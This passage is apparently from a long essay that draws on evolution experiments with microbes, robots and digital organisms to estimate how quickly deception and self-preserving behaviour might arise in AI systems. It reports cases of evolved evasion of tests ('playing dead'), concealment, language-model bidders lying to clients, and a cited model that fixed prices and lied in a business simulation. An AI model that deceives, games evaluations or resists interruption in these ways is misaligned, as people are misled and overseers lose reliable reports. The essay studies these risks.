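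The waiting-time formulas treat the advantage of each step as fixed and leave out competition from other improvements. In this population, the same step was slightly useful, then harmful, then useful again, and rival improvements suppressed it during the first useful period. Similarly, a deceptive habit in AI systems that improves a variant's chances by 1% may disappear while other variants are gaining 10% from ordinary improvements, unless it happens to arise in one of those variants.

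The number 31,500 also comes from the only success among twelve populations. In August 2024, when the experiment had reached 80,000 generations, Barrick wrote that the other eleven still couldn't use citrate. That is one success in about 910,000 generations, counting the successful population only until it succeeded. If the chance had been the same in every generation, that total would be the best estimate of the average wait, but with a single success the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 160,000 to 36 million generations. The chance clearly wasn't constant, so these estimates are rough, but they show that it would be misleading to call 31,500 generations the typical time.

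Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed many replay experiments in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and found that closely related populations often evolve in similar ways, especially in overall performance. Citrate use is unusual, and they treat it as an example of an outcome that depended on a particular history.

### Citrate users within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate, some after only 12 generations. In some flasks citrate was the only food. Other flasks resembled Lenski's, with a little glucose or glycerol as well as citrate, but the team transferred the cells every seven days instead of every day. The cells used up the glucose or glycerol in about a day, then starved for most of the week while citrate remained plentiful.

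With weekly transfers and as little citrate as in Lenski's flasks, 15 of 16 flasks of the common laboratory strain K-12 produced citrate users within nine weeks. 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's starting strain did too. Cells without the *citT* gene never produced citrate users. The team sequenced four strains and found the same kinds of change as in the long-term experiment, with extra copies of *citT*, new promoters for it and changes affecting *dctA*. They concluded that the experimental conditions made citrate use rare in Lenski's flasks.

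Their explanation is that daily transfers interrupt the selection. Extra copies of *citT* help a cell only in the hours after the glucose runs out, and they are a burden when the cell has to compete on glucose again. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, add that bacteria also lose duplications easily, at about 1% per cell per generation. That loss would roughly cancel the 1% advantage that Leon and colleagues measured in the ancestor. Because they engineered their version to avoid such losses, the real first step may have been even less useful than their figures suggest.

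Blount and Lenski replied in an essay, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They accepted the experiments and the data, but noted that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks when they used potentiated cells and plates with citrate as the food. The trait was still rare under the conditions of their original experiment.

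Blount and Lenski did object to the claim that no new genetic information had evolved, comparing it to saying that a new book contains no new information because its words appear in other books. The claim is part of a wider argument about evolution, since Scott Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute's Center for Science and Culture, which promotes intelligent design. But the two groups largely agree about what happened to the DNA. The bacteria already had the transporter gene and began to use it in new conditions.

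Leon and colleagues gave what seems to me the most useful reply.

When citrate is the only food left for days, cells that can't use it can't divide, so even a weak ability to use it is a huge advantage. It no longer matters whether the cell's other mutations make active *citT* a little better or worse, and the cell doesn't have to compete with others that have become better at growing on glucose.

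Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, have since emphasized the choice of strain more. In Lenski's strain, the gene that K-12 cells use to switch on *dctA* is broken, so the strain needs an additional mutation before it can use citrate well. They estimate that about one cell in $10^{14}$ would have both this mutation and an active *citT*, and say that about $10^{14}$ cells had lived in the experiment by generation 33,000. On this view, no preparatory mutations were necessary, and twelve flasks of K-12 would probably all have gained the ability quickly.

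Their calculation multiplies the two rates as though neither mutation could spread before the other arose. In the frozen samples, however, the *citT* duplication appeared first. It was present by generation 31,500, while the *dctA* mutation was missing from the citrate users sequenced from the next thousand generations and present in one of the two sequenced from generation 33,000. The broken gene also can't explain why even weak citrate use took so long, because Lenski's strain evolved weak citrate use in half of the flasks with weekly transfers. It may well explain part of the delay between weak and full use.

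The 2016 experiments show that *E. coli* doesn't need 30,000 generations of preparation when citrate use is the only way to grow. Preparation may still have been necessary under daily transfers, where the first step gave an advantage of a percent or two at most.

### What the generation count leaves out

Both 12 and 31,500 are correct counts, but they differ partly because a generation took longer in the experiment with weekly transfers. Its 12 generations took two weeks, in which time the long-term experiment goes through 93. Starving cells hardly divide, but they can still acquire mutations, and a citrate user that arises among them can multiply. Counting generations therefore makes the weekly experiment look faster than it was, although nine weeks is still far shorter than 15 years.

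The number of individuals matters too. Each flask in which citrate was the only food began with about three billion cells, so even a mutation that occurs once in a billion copies was probably present at the start. Someone who compares a hundred AI variants per round would need 30 million rounds to examine three billion.

The number of generations also depends on where the count begins. Citrate use appeared 31,500 generations after the population was founded, but at most about 2,500 generations after the first step toward it became clearly useful. It then took roughly another 1,500 generations to become effective. For most of the 31,500 generations, the population was adapting to glucose.

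### A virus with a new way in

Phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, evolved a new ability much faster, even though the ability needed several mutations. The virus uses its J protein to attach to LamB, a protein on the surface of the cell. In *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda* (2012), Meyer, Dobias and colleagues grew the virus with *E. coli* in 96 flasks. Within 20 days, the virus in 24 of the flasks had evolved to enter cells through a different surface protein, OmpF.

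This required four mutations in the gene for J. The mutations depend on one another, as the parts of a complex trait do. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* describes a virus that has seven mutations in J and can use OmpF. The virus lost this ability when the researchers reversed just one of them.

Some of the four mutations helped the virus to infect cells through LamB, so selection favoured them before the virus could use OmpF. If all four had been useless until they were present together, they would have taken far longer than 20 days to evolve. The host then evolved resistance. *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* explains that *E. coli* tends to do this by a mutation in the gene *malT*, which reduces the production of LamB. This mutation is common because the gene contains a repeated sequence that is prone to copying errors.

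*Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* found that host resistance made mutations leading towards OmpF more favourable, but only for viruses that already had some of the earlier mutations in J. The order of events therefore mattered, whereas researchers had at first thought that the virus simply responded to the shortage of LamB. The earlier mutations had also made the virus more infectious, which increased the pressure on the host to become resistant. As with the parasites in Avida, each side's evolution made the other's next step advantageous.

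A bacterium divides into two, but a phage that bursts its host can release around a hundred copies, so a phage population can change much more in one generation than a bacterial population can.

### Flagella regained in four days

The fastest case involves the most complicated structure, the flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria use to swim. A cell needs dozens of genes to build and run one. In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system* (2015), Taylor, Mulley and colleagues deleted the master gene that switches on flagellum production in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They put the bacteria on soft agar, where a colony that can't move soon exhausts the food around it. Within 96 hours, some had flagella again and were swimming.

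The bacteria needed two mutations to move again. The cell has another regulator, related to the missing one, that normally controls genes for taking up nitrogen. The first mutation made this regulator far more active, so that it also switched on the flagellar genes and the bacteria could move slowly. The second changed the regulator itself so that it controlled flagella better and nitrogen uptake worse. Each mutation helped immediately, because any movement brought the bacteria to fresh food.

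This is very weak evidence about how long a flagellum takes to evolve, because the bacteria still had every part of it, but it is good evidence that deleting the control of a complex trait doesn't delete the machinery for it. Likewise, if training suppresses a behaviour in an AI system but leaves the machinery for it intact, the number of changes needed to restore the behaviour may have little to do with its complexity.

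### Yeast that grow in clusters

Yeast normally live as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) selected yeast for sinking quickly. Each day they let the tubes stand and used only the yeast at the bottom to start the next culture. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days all ten populations consisted mainly of branching, snowflake-shaped clusters.

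Ratcliff's group later found that disabling one gene, *ACE2*, is enough to make yeast grow in snowflake-shaped clusters. A yeast cell reproduces by growing a bud. Without this gene, yeast loses the last step of cell division, so the buds stay attached and the yeast becomes multicellular.

The later changes look more like construction. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues continued the selection for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. All five populations that grew without using oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, around 20,000 times larger than the original ones. Their cells became longer, and the clusters' branches grew around one another, so breaking one branch no longer broke the cluster apart. Populations that used oxygen were under the same daily selection for sinking, but their clusters stayed small.

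In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the yeast had also doubled their whole set of chromosomes. This happened within the first 50 days and lasted for the rest of the 1,000 days studied. Laboratory yeast usually lose extra chromosome sets over time, but here selection preserved the doubling because it made cells larger and longer, which made clusters larger.

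### Bacteria that evolved to mutate in the right place

The cases so far involved selection for what an organism could do. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) also selected for how readily it could change. They required lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it. At first, each switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce one in time, it died out, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a lineage that had succeeded.

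After about three years of this, one lineage had evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in which copying errors were up to 10,000 times as common as before. These errors switched cellulose production on and off. A high chance of having different offspring doesn't benefit a single cell, at least until conditions change. The sequence evolved because whole lineages survived or died according to how quickly they could switch.

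The mutations were still random, but the lineage's history had made potentially useful ones far more common, much as coevolution with parasites did in Avida.

### Redeployed and built

| New ability | When it appeared | Changes needed | What was already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrate use, daily transfers | By 31,500 generations, in 1 of 12 populations | One duplication for weak use, after at least two preparatory mutations | A working transporter |
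| Citrate use, weekly transfers | From 12 generations, in most flasks of K-12 | Extra copies or a new promoter for one gene, then more activity from another | Both transporters |
| New receptor for phage lambda | Within 20 days, in 24 of 96 flasks | Four mutations in one gene | A protein that attached to another receptor |
| Regained flagella | Within 4 days | Two mutations | Every part of the flagellum and a related regulator |
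| Small yeast clusters | Within 60 days, in 10 of 10 populations | The loss of one gene is enough | Reproduction by budding |
| Visible yeast clusters | Within about 3,000 generations, in 5 of 5 populations without oxygen | Many, including longer cells | Small clusters |
| Mutation-prone switch | About three years | Several mutations | Genes that control cellulose production |

Citrate use and the regained flagella are the clearest cases of reusing existing parts, because the bacteria already had the parts and needed to switch them on. Phage lambda falls between reusing parts and building new ones, since it altered an existing protein until it could do something new. The large yeast clusters and the mutation-prone switch come closest to building new parts, because the entangled branches and the lengthened repeat weren't there at the start. Both still developed through intermediate forms that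 selection favoured.

New abilities can also evolve through gene duplication, because one copy of the gene can change while the other keeps its original function. Roth and Maisnier-Patin cite an experiment in which bacteria evolved a new gene function this way within 3,000 generations.

The times in the table correlate more closely with the strength of selection and the value of the early steps than with the complexity of the finished trait. None of these cases shows how long it takes to assemble dozens of new parts, as the Avida lineage did for EQU. The table also favours fast results, because researchers rarely write papers about abilities that failed to appear.

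Few of these traits are goal-directed. A yeast cluster sinks because it is heavy, and does not correct its course. Swimming is the best candidate, since bacteria can use flagella to reach food from different starting points, but *Pseudomonas* had evolved that ability long before the experiment and only had to recover it. Phage lambda comes closest to a contest between opponents, but no individual virus switches to another receptor when it meets a resistant cell. The population changed because viruses with different J proteins left more copies, so the new ability isn't a strategic trait.

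## How quickly goal-directed and deceptive behaviour evolves in simulated agents and robots

Few of the new abilities that microbes evolved in the laboratory were behaviours. Robots and simulated agents provide some of the missing evidence, because researchers can start them with random behaviour and count the generations until they do something useful. In most of these experiments, a small neural network controls each robot. It multiplies each sensor reading by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results to set the speed of the wheels. The weights are the robot's genes, and they start out random, so the robot drives randomly at first.

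### Driving, recharging and chasing

In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), Floreano and Keller review several of these experiments, mostly from their own laboratories. In the simplest, two-wheeled robots with eight distance sensors each had to drive around a looping maze, and the most efficient ones supplied the genes for the next generation. Three populations of 80 robots evolved separately. In fewer than 100 generations, most of the robots drove without hitting the walls.

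The robots had also adapted to details that nobody had specified. Each robot had six sensors on one side and two on the other, and the best robots in all three populations drove with the six-sensor side in front. They kept to about half their top speed, because the sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots crashed.

Returning to a charger took a little longer to evolve. The robot's simulated battery lasted for 50 cycles of sensing and moving, but the trial lasted for 150, so a robot had to recharge at least twice to last the whole trial. It could recharge on a black patch in one corner, with a light behind it. The researchers scored robots on wheel speed and distance from the walls, with no points for recharging. After 200 generations in a single population of 100, the best robots explored the arena widely and returned to the patch when about 10% of their charge was left.

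This bears on Drexler's observation that a model's own persistence isn't part of its training objective. Staying charged wasn't part of the robots' objective either, but a robot with a flat battery couldn't score, so selection favoured recharging anyway. The same could happen to an AI agent if interruptions reduce its reward and it has some means of preventing them. The robots were very well equipped to recharge, because their designers had given them a battery gauge, a floor sensor that detected the charging patch and two light sensors for finding it.

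Floreano and Keller also describe a contest between 80 predators and 80 prey. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators but detected them only within half a centimetre, while the predators had a camera that could detect prey up to a metre away. In ten simulated runs of 100 generations, both sides kept changing their strategies. In one run, the predators first chased the prey and later backed up against a wall and waited. Prey speeding along the walls noticed them too late, because a predator's body reflected less infrared light than the white wall.

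The ambush evolved from random driving in under 100 generations. It is a strategic trait, since it works only if the prey fails to react in time. The strategy didn't last, and after some more generations the prey spun on the spot, which made them harder to approach from a side without sensors, and backed away from any predator they detected. Earlier in the same run, the predators had lost the ability to avoid walls because they nearly always caught the prey before they could hit one.

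### Counting steps and learning from mistakes

Avida's organisms start with even less than a random network. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013), the ancestor was a 100-instruction program that could only copy itself. The team added instructions for moving, turning, sensing the current cell and comparing numbers, and gave each organism a winding trail of food. Each new trail cell an organism reached doubled its bonus, and each step off the trail halved it. No sensor showed where the trail ended, so the team expected the best organisms to step one cell too far and then stop.

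In one of 50 populations, an organism did better than that on trails that turned right. It counted its steps and turned back without leaving the trail. The counter was a loop of 16 instructions, and the organism needed 14 of them for trails in at least one direction.

The counter evolved slowly during a run of about 11,200 generations. The ability to move appeared within seven generations and nearly doubled fitness. One part of the future loop was in place by about generation 360 but brought no immediate advantage. Another part first appeared around generation 1,570, through three simultaneous mutations that reduced fitness by 3%. A later mutation completed that part and nearly quadrupled the organism's running speed. The two parts merged into one loop at generation 3,300, with no effect on fitness, and the loop reached its final form around generation 8,700.

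Even then it didn't work on right-turning trails. Around generation 9,625, a copying error inserted an instruction earlier in the program and pushed one of the loop's instructions to position 128. That instruction stores its own position, and the loop ends when the step count matches the stored number. The loop therefore ended after 127 steps, which happened to be the distance from the third turn to the end of both right-turning trails.

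The counter did not work on other trails. When the team lengthened a familiar right-turning trail, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turning trail, it went the wrong way at the first turn, took a few steps and stopped, without ever copying itself. Following a trail by its cues is goal-directed in a limited way, but the counter adds almost no plasticity, in Lee and McShea's sense of finding a course from different starting points.

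Selecting for a general ability can easily produce a shortcut of this kind instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed the answer every generation so that evolution couldn't build it into the networks. Networks evolved that scored highly while ignoring nearly everything they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. The experimenters fixed this by putting the objects in random order.

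Real learning has evolved in Avida too. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, started with an ancestor that could neither learn nor move, and evolved populations in four environments with varied food trails. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution of learning is key to better artificial intelligence*, some organisms could take one wrong turn, associate the signal there with the correct direction and finish the trail without another mistake. Some could relearn when the researchers switched the signals halfway. This ability is much more flexible than counting to 127, because it works with signals whose meaning the organism's ancestors couldn't have known. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), who chose associative learning to study how early mutations make later traits more likely to evolve, call it "rare yet evolvable".

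### Foraging without a score

In all of these experiments, the designers decided which behaviour earned points, but Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used no points in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents live on a grid of land and water and need water, energy and biomass, which is the material for making offspring. An agent can rest, turn, move, eat, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack. It can reproduce only if it has gathered enough resources to give some to its child, which receives a copy of the parent's network with random noise added to every weight. Agents lose health and eventually die if they run short of a resource or grow old, and whatever they were carrying stays where they died.

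Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation". This is close to what Müller and colleagues call an ecosystem scenario, though people designed the world. The agents' networks have about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, start with random weights and have no memory. Runs lasted up to 2 million time steps, and the largest supported more than 60,000 agents at once.

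The main experiment simulated a beach. Agents that began on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied. Some of the sea agents wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on the beach. In a typical run without a compass, nearly all the biomass had moved from the sea to the land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at around 185,000.

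Other agents had a compass that showed which way they were facing. In a typical run with a compass, some agents began making trips inland and back at about 150,000 steps, collecting the biomass that dead agents had left behind. By 200,000 steps they had cleared it from the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as having evolved once the loose biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak.

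| Grid | Agents at the start | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Every run with a compass on a grid of 256 by 256 or larger produced mining, but there were only four runs per size. In a second batch at 256 by 256, 15 of 16 runs did. The shape of the land also mattered. With a compass and a 512 by 512 grid, mining evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, and no rule that simple works in the other two landscapes.

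The behaviour is probably simpler than the term "foraging expedition" suggests, because an agent senses how much water it is carrying and which way it is facing, and a rule like "when water is low, head west" would get it home.

In the beach runs with a compass, mining began after 10,000 to 145,000 steps. Bejjani and colleagues don't report how long agents lived or how many generations passed, so these figures can't be converted into generations. Mining in the slowest run would have taken 145 generations to begin if each lasted 1,000 steps, or 1,450 if each lasted 100.

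Larger worlds clearly helped. In a larger set of runs, mining began at about six times the rate on the 512 grid as on the 128 grid, and a compass raised the rate about 35-fold. Bejjani and colleagues argue that a large world is more than a collection of small ones. They compared four runs at 512 by 512 with 64 runs at 128 by 128, covering the same total area, and found mining in all four large worlds but far less reliably in the small ones. This comparison doesn't quite settle the matter, because even if a large world worked exactly like sixteen small ones side by side, it would succeed more often than any one of them. Only one region would have to produce the behaviour before it could spread to the others. The large world would also survive more often, because its population would die out only if all sixteen regions failed.

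Mutation size also mattered. Mining evolved in at least three of four runs across a roughly thirteenfold range of sizes, but populations tended to die out when mutations were ten times smaller or larger than the usual setting.

Bejjani and colleagues also let agents attack, in a world that was all ocean. An attack killed every agent in the squares just ahead, and the attacker could then eat what the victims carried. Agents that could see their surroundings evolved to attack rarely and accurately, with about three kills for every four attacks. On the 512 grid, agents without vision attacked three times as often and made half as many kills per attack. When the team halved the damage an attack did, agents attacked less. Aggression evolved without anyone rewarding it, as Hendrycks would expect, but how often agents attacked depended on how much they gained from it.

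### Parasites, hidden food and playing dead

The first strategic-looking behaviour in a software world was a form of cheating in Tierra, which Thomas Ray built before Avida existed. Selection in Tierra favoured only fast copying, so programs became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how some programs, which Ray called parasites, then began to run the copying code of other programs and so could become shorter still. Ray had prevented programs from writing to one another's memory, but they could still run one another's code.

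Tierra's parasites are good evidence that exploitation can evolve without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence about strategic traits, because a parasite can run another program's code without adjusting to anything that program does.

Robots that hid food from one another come closer to deception. In Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, groups of ten simulated robots searched an arena three metres square. Food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost one for each at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of the ten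 robots fit around it.

Mitri and colleagues evolved 20 separate lines of robots for 500 generations. Each robot had 11 inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light, through 33 weights that started at random values. In each generation, the best 200 of 1,000 robots supplied the genes for the next.

At first the robots flashed at random, about half the time, wherever they were. They soon evolved to find the food and stay there, so blue light became concentrated around it, and other robots evolved to drive towards blue light. To measure how much the light gave away, the team divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them from most to least blue, and recorded the share of time $p_q$ that the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$. The information index is

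$$I = \frac{\ln 4 + \sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q}{\ln 4}$$

The index is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 when its rank is always the same. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, the value it would have if, for instance, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%.

By then, a robot that lit up near the food attracted competitors and lost points. The index fell steeply over the next 30 generations. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near food than near poison. In all but one of those generations, they were also less likely to light up near food than elsewhere in the arena.

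The robots never completely stopped lighting up at the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% kept their lights off there, but 11.2% had them on for more than half of their time there. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became a less useful guide to the food, fewer robots followed it, so lighting up was less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. Selection for deception might weaken in AI systems for a similar reason, because a system gains less by falsifying its reports once its overseer has stopped relying on them.

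The way the robots' signal arose also helps to explain the speed. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal brings no benefit until others respond to it, and a response brings none until there is a signal, so either part can disappear before the other evolves. Mitri's robots didn't have to evolve a signal first, because random flashing by robots gathered at the food already carried information. Robots that followed the light benefited immediately, and once others were following it, robots benefited from switching theirs off.

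Lehman and colleagues describe more active deception in related experiments. Where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, some competitors evolved to light up at the poison instead. Others kept lighting up at the food but parked behind it, where the rest couldn't see them. Floreano and Keller report that robots in groups of close relatives readily evolved to signal the location of food, even to their own disadvantage, but that unrelated robots selected individually never did. Robots with the same kind of light and the same kind of network could evolve to signal honestly or to conceal food, depending on whose success selection rewarded.

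Lehman and colleagues describe the best-known case of evolved deception, which involved Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

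The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to "play dead" by stopping copying themselves when they received those numbers, and to copy quickly the rest of the time. The Z80 programs that stopped early during tests did something similar. Ofria then made the test's inputs random, like those in the normal environment. The speeds still crept up, because organisms now performed the functions that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then out-copy its rivals.

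Playing dead worked only because the test differed from normal life, and Ofria could remove that difference. The second trick worked without any such difference, so a more realistic test couldn't have stopped it. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the population itself and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Boudry and Friederich count on designers to stop deception as it builds up. Ofria responded well, but his first fix left another loophole. He also knew something was wrong because he could see speeds rising in the main population. An AI developer whose only evidence of honesty comes from tests would have no such warning.

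The story is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions, and they don't report how many runs or generations this one involved.

### Narrow tricks and general drives

| Behaviour | Time to appear | Success | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding walls | Under 100 generations | 3 of 3 populations | Distance sensors connected to the wheels |
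| Returning to a charger | By 200 generations | The only population | A battery gauge, a light to steer by and a sensor for the charger |
| Counting steps | About 9,600 generations | 1 of 50 populations | Instructions for moving, sensing and comparing |
| Trips inland | 30,000 to 145,000 time steps | 12 of 12 beach runs with a compass on the three largest grids | A compass, and ready-made actions for eating and reproducing |
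| Dimming the light near food | By about 50 generations | On average across 20 lines | A light, a camera, a food detector and competition for space |

Boudry's figure of thousands of generations is clearly too high for the last of these. The robots went from random weights to concealing food in about 50 generations. But only the connections between existing parts had to evolve. The robot already had a food detector and a switch for its light, and a single strongly negative weight between the two could produce most of the concealment. Step counting, which needed more than a dozen instructions in the right order, took almost 200 times as long and evolved only once.

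AI systems that work with people also have what simple deception requires. They send messages, receive information about who is reading and what that person can check, and often get rewards that depend on what the reader believes. Judging by the robot experiments, selection could produce a habit such as leaving failures out of a report within tens of generations, provided that the habit gives an advantage from the start.

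This only partly supports Boudry's critics, because the drives he had in mind would have to guide behaviour in situations that the system's ancestors never met. None of these experiments showed anything close to that. The homing robots kept themselves charged, but if someone had moved the light to the opposite corner, they would probably have followed it there. Floreano and Keller call this a major issue for their field, because evolved robots often depend on peculiarities of the place where they evolved and do much worse elsewhere.

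One remedy they mention is to score each robot in several different environments. This helps make a useful behaviour more robust, and it should do the same for a harmful one. AI developers already train and test their systems on many different tasks. If concealment raised scores on many of those tasks, selection would favour a general disposition to conceal over a separate trick for each. None of the robot experiments reviewed here rewarded concealment in more than one setting, so the 50 generations that Mitri's robots needed can't be used to estimate how long such a disposition would take to evolve.

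## Whether today's language models already contain strategic behaviour

Mitri's robots began with random weights, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human text before it works as an agent, much of it about people who lie, bargain and keep secrets. If a model already deceives people when doing so is advantageous, selection only has to spread the behaviour, which can take a few generations.

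### Bidders that lie

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and two private profiles stating what the bidders could really offer. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior developer could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so each has something to hide from the client.

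The bidders were six models from 2025. GPT-4o played the client and picked a winner from the bidders' statements alone. It also played an auditor, which compared each statement with the bidder's private profile and counted the false claims. In one version of the test, the instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves if that would win the deal. In the other, the instructions told bidders to highlight their strengths and didn't mention deception.

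When each bidder made a single proposal, bidders with permission to deceive made at least one false claim in 90% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model. Bidders who were told nothing about deception did so in 84% to 94% of sessions. An average session contained three or four false claims.

Ying and colleagues then let one bidder revise its strategy. The agent took part in a session, learned the result, reflected on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. The underlying model stayed the same. A single revision had these effects:

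| Model | Win rate, deception allowed | Win rate, deception not mentioned | Sessions with a false claim, deception not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12% → 56% | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| DeepSeek | 4% → 24% | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| Kimi | 0% → 30% | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Grok | 10% → 42% | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| Gemini | 6% → 46% | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |

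Win rates rose steeply, but deception was already so common that it could not increase much. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's average number of false claims per session hardly changed, from 3.88 to 3.82 (the paper's text reports a rise), while the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 70% to 82%. This is consistent with Qwen refining something it already did. The experiment can't rule out that it also learned to write better bids in ways unrelated to lying.

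The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in game theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. The experiment couldn't show that deception is stable in this sense, because it had no population of competing variants. One agent thought about one session and rewrote the instructions, but nothing compared the new instructions with the old ones and kept whichever did better, so this was directed variation without selection.

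GPT-4o was both client and auditor, so any blind spot it has could affect the win rates and the count of lies. Two human experts checked 50 sessions. They agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time and mostly agreed about which turns were deceptive, so the counts of lies are fairly credible.

The win rates are harder to trust. The client had to name one of two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. They do in a version of the test where the bidders debated each other. But in the single-proposal sessions with deception allowed, Qwen won 12% of the time as the first bidder and 2% as the second, and the paper doesn't explain the other 86%. A bidder that is no better than its rival should win about half the time, so some of Qwen's jump to 56% may come from a starting figure that was too low.

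In a smaller test with three models and 10 scenarios, the team added advice before the revision. Gemini won every session after being advised not to lie. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session after this advice, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without advice, so Gemini's wins don't show that honesty is a winning strategy. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of false claims.

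They also argue that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. They took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine after advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time after advice to be honest. The difference for Qwen is about three wins, and every scenario was still a contest for a contract.

The sessions before any revision are the more important evidence here, because in them models deceived a client without being instructed to. Newer models can behave similarly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

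### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws them out

Today's models may still lack some strategic behaviour, and whether training could supply it depends on what reinforcement learning can do. The best evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where the model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The equivalent question in biology is whether selection is working on new or existing variation.

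The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail the first time, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Comparing a model before and after training on a single attempt ($k=1$) therefore measures reliability, while comparing over many attempts (large $k$) shows whether training has enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

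Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models (the versions before that training) when allowed one attempt per problem, but fewer when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

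A base model could in principle reach correct answers by lucky guessing, so Yue and colleagues read its answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, however, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

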